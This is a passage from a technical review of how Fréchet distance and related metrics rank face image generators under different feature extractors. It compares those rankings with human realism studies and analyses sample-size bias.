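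Normalising doesn't fix the problem with Inception-v3, however. The kernel distance on the normalised embeddings still favours Projected FastGAN by nearly two to one, and that generator's lead in recall widens from 6.6 to 9.0 percentage points. The two FDs differ by about 4% both before and after normalising, so they are better treated as a near tie whose order can change with preprocessing. With CLIP and DINOv2, the ratio between the generators hardly changes, and with ArcFace it widens in StyleGAN2's favour.

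### Real celebrities scored as if a generator had made them

Sarıtaş and Ekenel tested extractors on CelebA-HQ, reasoning that a measure of realism should give real photographs a good score. With every extractor, the real celebrity photographs were much further from FFHQ than StyleGAN2's fakes were, but the size of the gap varied a great deal between extractors.

| Extractor | FD, CelebA-HQ | FD, StyleGAN2 | Ratio | CelebA-HQ precision | CelebA-HQ recall |
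|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72.39 | 4.721 | 15.3 | 19.4% | 13.0% |
| CLIP | 34.08 | 2.173 | 15.7 | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| DINOv2 | 232.30 | 53.307 | 4.4 | 47.3% | 46.1% |
| ArcFace | 22.77 | 0.825 | 27.6 | 77.5% | 58.6% |

Sarıtaş and Ekenel call ArcFace promising, partly because it gives the real celebrity photographs the lowest FD of the four extractors. They count DINOv2 among the weaker extractors, partly because it gives those photographs the highest FD. But these distances are on different scales, and they themselves say such values are not directly comparable. The ratio column accounts for scale by dividing each distance by StyleGAN2's distance in the same feature space. The ratio for the real photographs is highest with ArcFace, at about 28, and lowest with DINOv2, at about four.

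This order doesn't depend on the choice of distance or on normalising the embeddings. With normalised embeddings, the ratios are 24 for ArcFace, about 16 or 17 for Inception-v3 and CLIP, and 4 for DINOv2. With the kernel distance on raw embeddings, the ratios are about 140 for ArcFace and about 6 for DINOv2.

A low ratio can also come from a bad score for StyleGAN2. DINOv2 may give the celebrity faces a low distance, or it may detect flaws in the generated faces that the other networks miss. The FD between two random halves of FFHQ would give each extractor a neutral baseline, but Sarıtaş and Ekenel don't report it. Given the table, though, this test can't be used as an argument for ArcFace's Fréchet distance.

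ArcFace's precision and recall are still the highest of the four. This is compatible with its ratio, because precision measures how many of the celebrities lie near some FFHQ face, while FD compares the means and spreads of the two populations. Suppose a single number describes each face, with a variance of 1 in every set and a mean of 0 for FFHQ, 1 for the celebrities and 0.1 for the fakes. The FDs from FFHQ are then 1 for the celebrities and 0.01 for the fakes, a ratio of 100. Yet nearly every celebrity is close to some FFHQ face, because values of 1 or 2 are common in FFHQ too.

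The same distinction explains Sarıtaş and Ekenel's two-dimensional maps of the embeddings. The celebrity and FFHQ faces mix only when the extractor is ArcFace; with the other extractors, each set dominates its own areas. Such maps mostly preserve which points are neighbours, so they show the same thing as the precision result and little about a shift of the whole population.

Such a shift is plausible because celebrities differ from the people in FFHQ in age, make-up and other traits that can affect a recogniser's embeddings. ArcFace's training set, MS1MV3, comes from a collection of celebrity photographs, so it may also include some of the same celebrities.

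DINOv2 is the only extractor that gives photographs of real celebrities a higher recall than StyleGAN2's fakes, at 46.1% against 17.2%. Anyone who assumes that real photographs should score well could use this result to argue for DINOv2, just as Sarıtaş and Ekenel use precision to argue for ArcFace. But they also offer the simpler explanation that, throughout the experiment, these measures reflect how close two sets of features are rather than the realism of the images.

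### Fréchet distance as a sum over directions

Lee and Kim make this explanation exact. They start from another way to define FD. Imagine moving the Gaussian for the real images onto the Gaussian for the generated ones as economically as possible. The cheapest route sends each point x to

$$T(x) = \mu_g + A\,(x-\mu_r)$$

where the matrix A reshapes the real cloud into the generated one. FD is the average squared distance that the points travel. Lee and Kim then choose a direction w of length 1 in the feature space and measure how much of the travel lies along it:

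$$FD(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x-T(x))\right)^2\right] = \left(w^{\top}(\mu_r-\mu_g)\right)^2 + w^{\top}(I-A)\,\Sigma_r\,(I-A)\,w$$

The first term is the difference between the means along w, and the second measures how much the cloud must be reshaped. The contributions from any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the total FD.

The toy generators A and B from the start of this reference both had an FD of 2, but decomposing it by number shows that their errors differ. The first number contributes the entire 2 for generator A, whose faces varied too little in that number and were slightly off in their mean. Each number contributes 1 for generator B, whose faces had the right variety but the wrong mean.

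It also covers errors in how the numbers vary together. In the earlier example, two numbers correlate at 0.8 among real faces and not at all among generated ones. Each number has the right mean and variance by itself, but still contributes about 0.21 to the FD of 0.42, because moving the cloud involves removing the correlation.

FD compares the mean and covariance of features from two sets of images and does not score individual pictures. One badly distorted face among 50,000 has only a small effect on these statistics, but 30,000 flawless photographs of people who wear more make-up than those in FFHQ can shift the mean a long way. This is how photographs of real celebrities can score worse than generated faces under every extractor, even when all the extractors work correctly. Changing the extractor changes which differences between the two populations count and how much.

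Lee and Kim also checked whether FID gives misleading scores for extra sampling steps on reference sets other than COCO. They repeated the experiment with six sets, including FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, each time generating pictures from captions of the reference images. With more steps, FID improved on both face sets, worsened on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and hardly changed on MJHQ, a set of images chosen for being attractive.

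The extra steps had moved the generated mean in a similar direction in all six cases, with cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.88. On COCO that movement led away from the reference photographs, and on the face sets it led towards them. This is mildly reassuring for FID on faces, since the failure on COCO doesn't carry over. It also means that the direction in which FID moves can depend on the reference set as much as on the change to the generator. (The six comparisons used different captions, so the generated pictures differed too.)

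Nobody appears to have applied the decomposition to the reversal between StyleGAN2 and LDM. Applying it to identity embeddings would show whether StyleGAN2's larger distance comes from a shifted mean or too little variety, which would help test the mode-collapse explanation.

### How much agreement to expect

Before these face studies, Morozov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation*, proposed replacing ImageNet classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels. They compared recent GANs on standard datasets other than ImageNet and found that self-supervised features gave more reasonable rankings than classifier features, which could often mislead. Ali Borji's review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) adds that FID often needs fewer images with self-supervised networks.

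Calling one ranking "more reasonable" than another requires an outside standard, and human ratings are the obvious one. The face results suggest that training without labels changes the rankings less than Morozov and colleagues hoped. SwAV, which was trained on ImageNet images without their labels, gives the same order as Inception-v3 for 13 of the 15 pairs in Kabra and Balakrishnan's table.

ImageNet results, which cover more generators, give a rough idea of how often the extractor changes which of two generators ranks higher. Yang and colleagues, whose work on the FD-loss was discussed earlier, scored many recent generators with six extractors. Ten of these generators, from the autoregressive and multi-step latent groups, form 45 pairs. Most pairs keep their order when the extractor changes. Compared with Inception-v3, DINOv2 reverses six pairs and CLIP reverses five, giving rank correlations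 of 0.73 and 0.78.

Four of the six DINOv2 reversals involve REG or SiT-REPA, two generators that learn partly from the features of a pretrained network, which is DINOv2 in their standard versions. Three of these reversals move REG or SiT-REPA ahead of a generator that doesn't learn this way. This resembles Projected FastGAN's advantage on Inception-v3 and is a reason to check how a generator was trained before trusting its DINOv2 distance.

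Extractors agree most easily when the generators differ widely in quality. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), Yang, Yang and colleagues kept six of twelve extractors, dropping those that duplicated others and those whose scores they could lower by matching ImageNet class counts. All six put StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN from 2022, well ahead of the older BigGAN and BigGAN-deep on ImageNet. Any sensible extractor should do that, so the result is little evidence of how extractors would rank generators of similar quality.

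On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL ranks ahead of the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 with 50 sampling steps by FID, but behind it by Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings. Vashist and colleagues report FIDs of 2.09 for StyleGAN-XL and 3.36 for DiT-XL/2, and DINOv2 distances of 318 and 169. With 125 steps, DiT-XL/2's FID of 2.07 matches StyleGAN-XL's to within the variation between runs, but its DINOv2 distance falls to 120. This closely resembles the equal-FID comparison on faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues single out StyleGAN-XL, among other generators, for its use of ImageNet pretraining.

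DINOv2 comes in four sizes, each with or without registers, which are extra inputs that reduce unusually large values in the network's internal features. Choosing DINOv2 therefore still leaves eight variants to pick from. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) scored five ImageNet generators with all eight. Registers consistently lowered the distance in the three smaller sizes, because they shrank the range of the feature values, but made little difference in the largest size.

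The researchers describe the agreement between variants as strong. The average correlation between two variants' scores was 0.847, but this includes a set of real validation photographs alongside the five generators, and a single outlier can raise a correlation. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which measures agreement on order alone, was 0.795, where 1 means that all eight variants give the same ranking.

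That figure is easier to judge after conversion to an average rank correlation between pairs of variants. With m = 8 variants and W = 0.795, and assuming no ties,

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1} = \frac{8(0.795)-1}{7} \approx 0.77$$

With five generators, swapping first with second and third with fourth gives a rank correlation of 0.8. The rankings from two DINOv2 variants therefore differ, on average, by slightly more than these two swaps. This agreement is good enough to separate strong generators from weak ones, but hardly enough to settle the order of generators with adjacent ranks.

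These are ImageNet generators, and the variants might agree more or less closely on faces. Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend the second-largest network without registers. Sarıtaş and Ekenel used a smaller one with registers, and its 21% gap between Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 was the narrowest among the three extractors that ranked StyleGAN2 higher. Repeating the comparison with the other seven variants would show whether DINOv2 networks in general rank StyleGAN2 higher or only the one they chose.

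## Which extractor agrees with human judgement, dataset by dataset

When extractors rank face generators differently, human judgement can help choose between them. If people find one generator's faces harder to tell from photographs, a good score should usually rank that generator higher. Researchers have tested this on four datasets. DINOv2 agrees with human judgement far better than Inception-v3 on two of them and about equally well on a third. On the fourth, FFHQ, neither extractor agrees closely with human judgement, and the data cover too few generators to show which does better.

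### How the largest study measured realism

Stein and colleagues measured how often people misjudged whether images were real or fake, using 41 generators across CIFAR10, ImageNet, LSUN Bedroom and FFHQ. They paid 1,036 participants, who gave more than 207,000 answers. Each participant was assigned one generator, and each generator had at least 25 participants. Participants completed 40 practice trials and then 200 test trials, half of them with real photographs. In each trial, they viewed one image for as long as they wanted, judged whether it was real or fake, and then saw the correct answer.

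The practice and feedback let participants learn a generator's typical flaws, which made the test demanding. The error rate also includes real photographs that people took for fakes. Participants who saw faces from InsGen, a GAN, judged 27.5% of the real photographs to be fake, while those who saw Projected GAN's faces misjudged 10.7%, although the photographs came from the same pool. The error rate therefore measures how well people can tell real and generated faces apart, rather than how convincing each picture is on its own.

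On CIFAR10, ImageNet and LSUN Bedroom, diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than any other type of generator, yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Computing the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings mostly corrected this. Stein and colleagues, who used the large ViT-L/14 version of DINOv2, recommend DINOv2 as a general replacement for Inception-v3.

On FFHQ, error rates did not differ significantly among GANs, diffusion models and transformers, and only the variational autoencoder did significantly worse. But the comparison included six GANs and just one generator of each other type, so it is weak evidence about diffusion models in general. The one diffusion model, LDM, may also have performed worse than it should have, because Stein and colleagues measured an FID of 8.11 for it, compared with the published 4.98, and could not explain the difference.

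### Agreement on each dataset

In October 2026, Ristori and colleagues used the same human error rates to compare a wider range of scores. The table gives the correlation between each score and the error rate. A low distance should go with a high error rate, so −1 would be perfect agreement, and a positive number means the less convincing generators tend to get better scores.

| Score | CIFAR10 (13 generators) | ImageNet (11) | LSUN Bedroom (7) | FFHQ (9) |
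|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD, DINOv2 | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| FD, Inception-v3 (FID) | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| FD, SimCLRv2 | −0.37 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| CMMD, a kernel distance on CLIP | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |
| Gaussian-kernel distance, DINOv2 | −0.93 | −0.46 | −0.95 | −0.79 |
| SAS, the researchers' own score | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.96 | −0.90 |

CIFAR10 is an easy test because its generators have FIDs ranging from 1.79 to 48.29, and people can see differences that large at a glance. Inception-v3 therefore agrees with human judgement nearly as well as DINOv2 does.

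On the bedroom images, Inception-v3 distances don't reflect human judgement. Stein and colleagues measured nearly equal FIDs of 2.23 for Projected GAN and 2.20 for the diffusion model ADM, but people misjudged 14.2% of the pictures in the Projected GAN test and 38.7% in the ADM test. The DINOv2 distances were 636 for Projected GAN and 60 for ADM, which correctly ranks ADM first by a wide margin.

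This kind of failure can hardly appear in the FFHQ column, where only one of the nine generators is a diffusion model. Inception-v3's respectable −0.61 on faces may therefore partly reflect which generators Stein and colleagues included, and it does not show that Inception-v3 suits faces better than bedrooms.

SimCLRv2, like DINOv2, learned from unlabelled images, but its distance agrees poorly with human judgement on every dataset, so training without labels evidently isn't enough to ensure agreement. The version of a network matters too. On ImageNet, Stein and colleagues found that the small CLIP network ViT-B/32 agreed with human judgement much less than the larger ViT-L/14 did. Kabra and Balakrishnan used ViT-B/32 in the face experiments that led them to recommend CLIP.

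### The nine face generators

A correlation doesn't show which generators cause the disagreement, so this table lists all nine in order of human error rate, with the distances Stein and colleagues measured at 256 × 256 pixels.

| Generator | Type | Human error rate | FID | FD, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleNAT | GAN | 29.9% | 2.11 | 229 |
| InsGen | GAN | 25.5% | 3.46 | 436 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 21.5% | 5.30 | 515 |
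| LDM | Diffusion | 18.6% | 8.11 | 227 |
| StyleSwin | GAN | 18.0% | 2.89 | 303 |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 17.3% | 9.02 | 393 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 16.0% | 2.26 | 240 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 12.0% | 3.46 | 592 |
| Efficient-VDVAE | Variational autoencoder | 8.8% | 34.88 | 514 |

The nine generators form 36 pairs. FID puts 24 of them in the same order as people do and ties on one, while DINOv2 matches people on 23. The two rank the generators about equally well, though not very accurately.

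Their mistakes are different, though. InsGen and Projected GAN have the same FID even though InsGen's error rate is more than twice as high, and DINOv2 ranks them correctly. DINOv2 gives almost the same distance to StyleGAN2-ADA and Efficient-VDVAE, which people separate easily and FID ranks correctly. Both extractors place StyleGAN-XL in the top three, but people place it seventh.

The table also supports an assumption behind Sarıtaş and Ekenel's comparison, that StyleGAN2 makes better faces than Projected GAN. The error rates for StyleGAN2-ADA and Projected GAN differ by 9.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. StyleGAN2-ADA and LDM differ by only 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3. That difference is too small to say which looks more realistic, so it can't show which ranking is right in the reversal that Kabra and Balakrishnan found between StyleGAN2 and a latent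 diffusion model.

### How much nine generators can establish

With so few generators, a correlation is very uncertain. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of z is roughly 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of generators. For nine generators it is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, so a 95% interval extends 0.80 either side of z. For DINOv2, r = −0.50 gives z = −0.55 and an interval from −1.35 to 0.25. Converting the ends back to correlations gives −0.87 and 0.25. The same calculation for the other scores on FFHQ gives:

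| Score on FFHQ | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FD, DINOv2 | −0.50 | −0.87 to 0.25 |
| FID | −0.61 | −0.91 to 0.09 |
| CMMD | −0.20 | −0.76 to 0.54 |
| Gaussian-kernel distance, DINOv2 | −0.79 | −0.95 to −0.26 |
| SAS | −0.90 | −0.98 to −0.59 |

The intervals for DINOv2 and Inception-v3 overlap almost completely, and both include zero. Overlap alone isn't a strict test, because both correlations come from the same nine generators and the same error rates. Williams's test accounts for this by using the correlation between the two distances, which is 0.35 for the nine generators in the table. It gives t ≈ 0.3, and significance would require about 2.4. The data are compatible with either extractor being clearly better on faces.

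For comparison, the ImageNet intervals are −0.93 to −0.29 for DINOv2 and −0.30 to 0.79 for Inception-v3. They overlap by only 0.01, so the evidence for DINOv2's advantage is much stronger there.

The correlations also depend heavily on one generator, Efficient-VDVAE, which has by far the worst FID and the lowest human error rate. The published figures for all nine generators give correlations of −0.60 for FID and −0.45 for DINOv2, close to those of Ristori and colleagues. Without Efficient-VDVAE, they weaken to −0.24 and −0.33, which puts DINOv2 slightly ahead. Most of FID's apparent agreement with people on faces therefore comes from scoring this one generator much worse than the rest.

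The small number of generators limits this comparison more than noise in the human ratings does. The nine error rates have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points, and this noise accounts for only about 5% of the variance between generators, so adding participants would help very little. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.5 from one of −0.8 with 80% power would take about 55 generators if the two correlations were independent, and fewer if the two scores were closely related.

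### Variety that raters cannot see

Perfect agreement with human error rate might not be desirable, because people who judge one picture at a time can't notice missing variety. Stein and colleagues show this with DiT, an ImageNet diffusion model with a setting called guidance that makes its pictures more typical of their class. Stronger guidance raised the human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, but it also made the pictures within each class less varied, which worsened the DINOv2 distance from 79 to 99.

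The same thing may be happening on FFHQ. DINOv2 ranks StyleGAN2-ADA and InsGen much lower than people do, and their recall on DINOv2 embeddings is very low, at 6% and 13%. LDM and StyleGAN-XL, which DINOv2 ranks higher than people do, have recalls of 44% and 43%. DINOv2 may therefore be correctly penalising a lack of variety in StyleGAN2-ADA and InsGen, even though their faces are convincing.

However, precision on DINOv2 embeddings, which is meant to measure quality, suggests otherwise. It is highest for Efficient-VDVAE, at 86%, and only 59% for StyleGAN2-ADA, even though people find StyleGAN2-ADA's faces far more convincing. So DINOv2 probably also misjudges the realism of some faces, and recall can't show how much of the disagreement comes from variety. Stein and colleagues warn that recall measures more than variety.

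They ruled out variety as the explanation for FID's poor agreement with human judgement on ImageNet by measuring the effective number of different pictures in each class. FFHQ has no classes, so that check can't be applied to it. On faces, they ruled out another explanation, that people mistake unusual real faces for fakes. Among 2,000 FFHQ photographs, the share of participants who called a photograph fake was essentially uncorrelated with how rare its embedding was (−0.03 for Inception-v3 and −0.02 for DINOv2).

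### Changing the distance instead of the extractor

CMMD combines CLIP embeddings with a kernel distance, and its −0.20 is the weakest result on FFHQ among the scores with the right sign. The interval is wide, so this is only weak evidence against CLIP. It also doesn't test the Fréchet distance on CLIP embeddings, which Ristori and colleagues don't report. But the result does not support the idea that CLIP's broad sensitivity to facial attributes makes it agree with viewers.

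The kernel distance on DINOv2 embeddings looks much better, at −0.79, and is statistically significant. It depends heavily on the kernel, which defines how similar two embeddings are. The −0.79 comes from a Gaussian kernel:

$$k(u,v)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=10$$

With the cubic kernel that KID uses, the correlation on the same dataset and extractor is −0.47. On ImageNet, the Gaussian kernel's correlation is −0.46, weaker than the Fréchet distance's −0.76. Ristori and colleagues conclude that neither kind of distance is better overall. Trying enough combinations of extractor and kernel on nine generators will eventually produce a strong correlation, so the −0.79 needs confirming on other face generators before anyone relies on it.

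Their own proposal, the saliency-accuracy score (SAS), does without a pretrained extractor. For each generator, they train a new classifier to tell its pictures from real ones. They then use Integrated Gradients, a method for estimating how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's decision. With a for the classifier's accuracy and s for the typical size of those contributions, suitably rescaled, the score is

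$$SAS = a + a^{100}(1-s)$$

A lower score is meant to indicate a more realistic generator. Because of the power of 100, the second term matters only when the classifier is almost perfect. At 95% accuracy the multiplier is 0.006, and at 99.4%, roughly the average on FFHQ, it is 0.55. The face classifiers are all so accurate that accuracy alone barely separates the generators, and much of the score comes from the pixel contributions. Those are larger for generators that fool people more often, but it's not obvious why this observed pattern should hold for new generators.

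SAS has the strongest correlation on FFHQ, at −0.90, but several things count against adopting it now:

- It needs 45,000 real and 45,000 generated pictures to train each classifier, and another 10,000 for validation.
- Scoring one generator takes about 35 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 25 for FD on DINOv2. Ristori and colleagues consider this likely excessive for checking every checkpoint during development.
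- The result depends on design choices. Summarising the pixel contributions by their entropy instead of their median cuts the FFHQ correlation to −0.62, and replacing the classifier with a vision transformer generally weakens agreement with people.
- The researchers compared these choices using the same nine error rates that produce the −0.90, so the figure is probably somewhat flattering.

On FFHQ, the classifiers also catch 99.5% of fakes from the generator they were trained on but 0.03% of fakes from the others, so they have learned something quite different from general realism. When Ristori and colleagues used the classifiers as feature extractors for an ordinary Fréchet distance, the correlation on FFHQ was −0.49, about the same as DINOv2's.

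### Checkpoints of a single face generator

FID agrees better with human judgement when all the pictures come from one training run. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN on a cleaned version of FFHQ and saved 24 checkpoints with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. They showed 20 people 1,440 pictures for 350 milliseconds each. Half were real photographs and half were generated, with 30 faces from each checkpoint.

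People judged more faces to be real when FID was lower. In a logistic regression, each extra point of FID cut the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. Participants also rejected faces from poor checkpoints faster, which suggests they were more confident. Individual opinions varied a lot, with agreement between participants at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On average, people judged the best synthetic faces to be real more often than they did the actual photographs.

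This fits the view of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that FID is dependable for following one training run. However, the study's design makes this result rather easy to obtain. Nierula and colleagues kept a checkpoint only if its FID was lower than that of every checkpoint they had already kept, so among the kept checkpoints FID always fell as training time increased. Any quantity that improves steadily during training would have ordered them equally well. The regression also includes the real photographs with an FID of 0, so part of the slope reflects the contrast between photographs and fakes.

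Nierula and colleagues then looked at individual faces for which human judgement differed greatly from the FID. Badly drawn glasses and odd skin texture made people reject faces from good checkpoints, and well-drawn glasses made some faces from worse checkpoints convincing. They conclude that FID systematically misses such local flaws.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. FID is computed per checkpoint, so all 30 faces from a checkpoint share one value. Some of those faces will inevitably be better or worse than that value suggests, even with a perfect metric. Showing a blind spot would require comparing two sets of faces that differ only in the quality of their glasses. If people noticed the difference and FID hardly changed, that would be strong evidence. The study didn't make that comparison or test any other extractor.

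### Missing glasses and badly drawn glasses

The claim that FID overlooks bad glasses is compatible with the earlier evidence that Inception-v3 responds strongly to accessories, because the number of faces with an accessory and the quality of that accessory are separate properties.

Suppose 20% of real faces wear glasses, and one Inception-v3 feature is 1 for a face with normal glasses, 0.9 for one with misshapen glasses and 0 for one without glasses. One generator puts misshapen glasses on 20% of its faces, and another never draws glasses.

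| Set of faces | Average of the feature | Contribution to the mean term |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.20 | – |
| 20% with misshapen glasses | 0.18 | 0.0004 |
| No glasses | 0 | 0.04 |

The generator without glasses gets a penalty 100 times as large, although none of its faces has a visible fault. A person would penalize the other generator more, rejecting many of its misshapen glasses and never noticing that the first generator draws none. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that an object classifier still classifies distorted glasses as glasses.

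It also means a developer could improve FID by adding glasses to more faces while making the average face less convincing. In Nierula and colleagues' selection of pictures, the faces with both good FID scores and good human ratings consistently had no glasses. No one has tested against human ratings whether CLIP or DINOv2 would detect misshapen glasses any better.

### Two human rankings that disagree

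Yang and colleagues, whose 2023 study reduced twelve extractors to six, used a different human test. They asked 100 people whether pictures from each generator looked photorealistic. Four of their five face generators also appear in Stein and colleagues' study, although the StyleGAN2 versions may differ.

| Generator | Judged photorealistic (Yang and colleagues) | Human error rate (Stein and colleagues) |
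|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 66% | 16.0% |
| InsGen | 58% | 25.5% |
| StyleGAN2 | 45% | 21.5% |
| Projected GAN | 39% | 12.0% |

Both studies rank Projected GAN last of the four models and InsGen above StyleGAN2, but StyleGAN-XL comes first in one study and third in Stein and colleagues'. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because StyleGAN-XL trails InsGen by more than four standard errors in Stein and colleagues' data.

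How well FID agrees with human judgement depends on the human study. For the five generators in Yang and colleagues' study, FID agrees with people on nine of the ten pairs, and the exception is that it ranks Projected GAN above StyleGAN2. In Stein and colleagues' data, it agrees on 24 of 36 pairs.

Stein and colleagues criticise Yang and colleagues' study because its participants had no practice and didn't know what the training photographs looked like, and because "photorealistic" can mean different things to different people. In a second test, Yang and colleagues showed people two sets of pictures side by side and asked which looked more plausible. People preferred StyleGAN2 to Projected GAN by 55% to 45%. Stein and colleagues object that one bad picture can decide how people judge a whole set. These criticisms are reasonable, and Stein and colleagues ask their own participants a clearer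 question. But trained participants who get feedback after every answer may notice flaws that an ordinary viewer never would, so untrained first impressions could matter more for some uses.

Yang and colleagues use their ratings to support a score that averages six extractors. In place of FD they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities within the real set with the pattern within the generated set. The result never exceeds 100, so it can be averaged across networks. The average puts all ten pairs of face generators in the same order as people do. Individual extractors do slightly worse:

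| CKA computed with | Pairs in the same order as people, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Average of six extractors | 10 |
| RepVGG, SwAV or MoCo-ViT | 9 each |
| ViT | 9, with one tie |
| ConvNeXt | 8 |
| CLIP-ViT | 7 |

FID also gets nine, so the average is ahead by a single pair. Some of the differences behind these counts are also tiny. The average scores run from 91.41 to 92.85, and InsGen and EqGAN, the fifth generator, differ by 0.05. CKA was designed to compare two descriptions of the same items, so its formula matches the first real photograph with the first generated face, the second with the second, and so on. This pairing is arbitrary for real and generated faces, so it's not clear what the score means.

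The class-matching test that Yang and colleagues used to exclude extractors is not entirely convincing either. Matching the class counts lowered the distance on FFHQ by 5.7% for Inception-v3 and by 3.8% for ResMLP, another image classifier. ConvNeXt passed, but this shows only that it doesn't share Inception-v3's particular weakness. Stein and colleagues found that the heatmaps of a ConvNeXt trained on a larger version of ImageNet had much the same narrow focus as Inception-v3's.

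### Face-recognition embeddings

None of these four studies tested a face-recognition embedding against human ratings. The case for ArcFace therefore rests on how it was trained, how it responds to edited and blurred faces, and how it ranks a few generators.

A first test would take little work, because Stein and colleagues have released their generated pictures and all the human responses. It would compute the Fréchet distance with ArcFace features for the nine FFHQ generators and add it to the table. Nine generators would be too few to rank ArcFace against DINOv2 or Inception-v3, but enough to reveal a serious failure, such as placing Efficient-VDVAE's faces ahead of StyleNAT's.

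## Why small image sets distort Fréchet distance

Most rankings of face generators use about 50,000 faces from each generator. The same code runs on only 100 faces, but the score will be far too high, even if the generator is perfect. This excess is called sample-size bias, and both terms of the Fréchet distance contribute to it.

### The error in the mean term

Take a perfect generator, whose embeddings follow the same distribution as the real ones, with covariance Σ. The true FD is zero. The average of n generated embeddings still misses the true mean by chance, and the expected squared miss is tr(Σ)/n. The average of m real embeddings misses it independently by tr(Σ)/m. The expected mean term is therefore

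$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_r-\hat\mu_g\|^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance of the embeddings over all directions. With 50,000 images in each set, the error is 0.004% of the total variance, which is negligible. With ten generated faces and 70,000 real ones, it is 10%.

### The larger error in the covariance term

A set of n embeddings can vary around its own average in at most n − 1 directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. Ten faces embedded with Inception-v3 therefore have no variance in at least 2,039 of the 2,048 directions, which makes their covariance matrix rank-deficient. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIND* that this happens whenever the number of images doesn't exceed the length of the embedding. Kabra and Balakrishnan's sets of 1,000 faces were too small to avoid it with Inception-v3, but not with their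 512-number extractors.

An idealised case shows the size of the distortion. Suppose the embeddings of real images have a variance of 1 in each of d directions, and the evaluator knows their mean and covariance exactly. A perfect generator supplies n images, with n much smaller than d.

1. The total variance of the real embeddings is d.
2. The total variance of the generated sample is also about d, because sample variances are right on average.
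3. That total has to fit into about n directions. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each of these directions gets a variance of about d/n.
4. The real covariance is the identity matrix, so the trace of the matrix square root in the FD formula is about n × √(d/n) = √(nd).

The covariance term is then roughly

$$d+d-2\sqrt{nd}=2d-2\sqrt{nd}$$

Divided by the total variance, this is 2 − 2√(n/d). The table also includes a generator whose faces have half the standard deviation of real faces in every direction. Its ratio is 1.25 − √(n/d).

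| Numbers per embedding | Images scored | Perfect generator | Generator with half the real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10 | 186% | 118% |
| 2,048 | 100 | 156% | 103% |
| 512 | 10 | 172% | 111% |
| 512 | 100 | 112% | 81% |
| Either | Unlimited | 0% | 25% |

(The formula runs a couple of percentage points low for 100 images and 512 numbers, because 100 is not all that small beside 512.)

With ten images, the shorter embedding only lowers the error from 186% to 172%. Even its best result, 112%, is useless as a measure of quality. A broken generator whose outputs all had exactly the average embedding would score 100% at any sample size, since it has no variance to misestimate. On 100 images, this generator would score better than the perfect one with either embedding.

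The bias also favours generators with too little variety. In every row with a limited number of images, the generator with half the real spread scores better than the perfect one. With 100 images and 2,048 numbers, a generator with about 22% of the real spread gets the lowest covariance term. This is a problem when scoring few-shot generators, which typically fail by producing near-copies of a few training faces.

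### Why the spread of variance matters more than the length

Real embeddings don't vary equally in every direction. For samples much larger than d, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, derive an expansion that shows what each direction contributes. Let λ_i be the variance along the i-th principal direction of the embeddings. For a perfect generator, exact reference statistics and Gaussian embeddings, the main part of the covariance error works out as

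$$\frac1n\left(\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i+\sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\right)$$

Most of the error comes from the second sum, which has one term for every pair of directions. Each term is smaller than both directions' variances, so directions with almost no variance add almost nothing, however many the embedding has.

When all d variances are equal, the error is (d + 1)/(4n) of the total variance. With 50,000 images, that is 1.0% for 2,048 directions and 0.26% for 512. The 512-direction embedding therefore reduces the error to about a quarter with many images. With only ten images, it barely reduces the error.

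If a 2,048-number embedding has all its variance spread evenly over 50 directions, its bias with 5,000 images is 0.26%. That is a tenth of the 2.6% bias of a 512-number embedding that varies equally in every direction.

This makes it hard to predict how much ArcFace's smaller output of 512 numbers reduces the bias. ArcFace is trained to place different people far apart, which may spread the variance fairly evenly, the worst case for bias. Inception-v3's variance on portraits could be concentrated in far fewer than 2,048 directions, because portraits contain few ImageNet objects. Computing the eigenvalues of both covariance matrices on FFHQ would show how evenly each extractor spreads its variance.

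### The bias in published FFHQ scores

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same StyleGAN2 generator on FFHQ using image sets of different sizes, always with equal numbers of real and generated images. They averaged ten evaluations at each size. The generator's FID more than halved as the sets grew.

Chong and Forsyth show that, for large N, the bias is close to K/N for a constant K that depends on the generator. FID plotted against 1/N should therefore form a straight line, and the line's value at 1/N = 0 estimates the score for unlimited images, which they call FID∞. A least-squares line through the three FFHQ scores gives FID ≈ 4.67 + 35,200/N.

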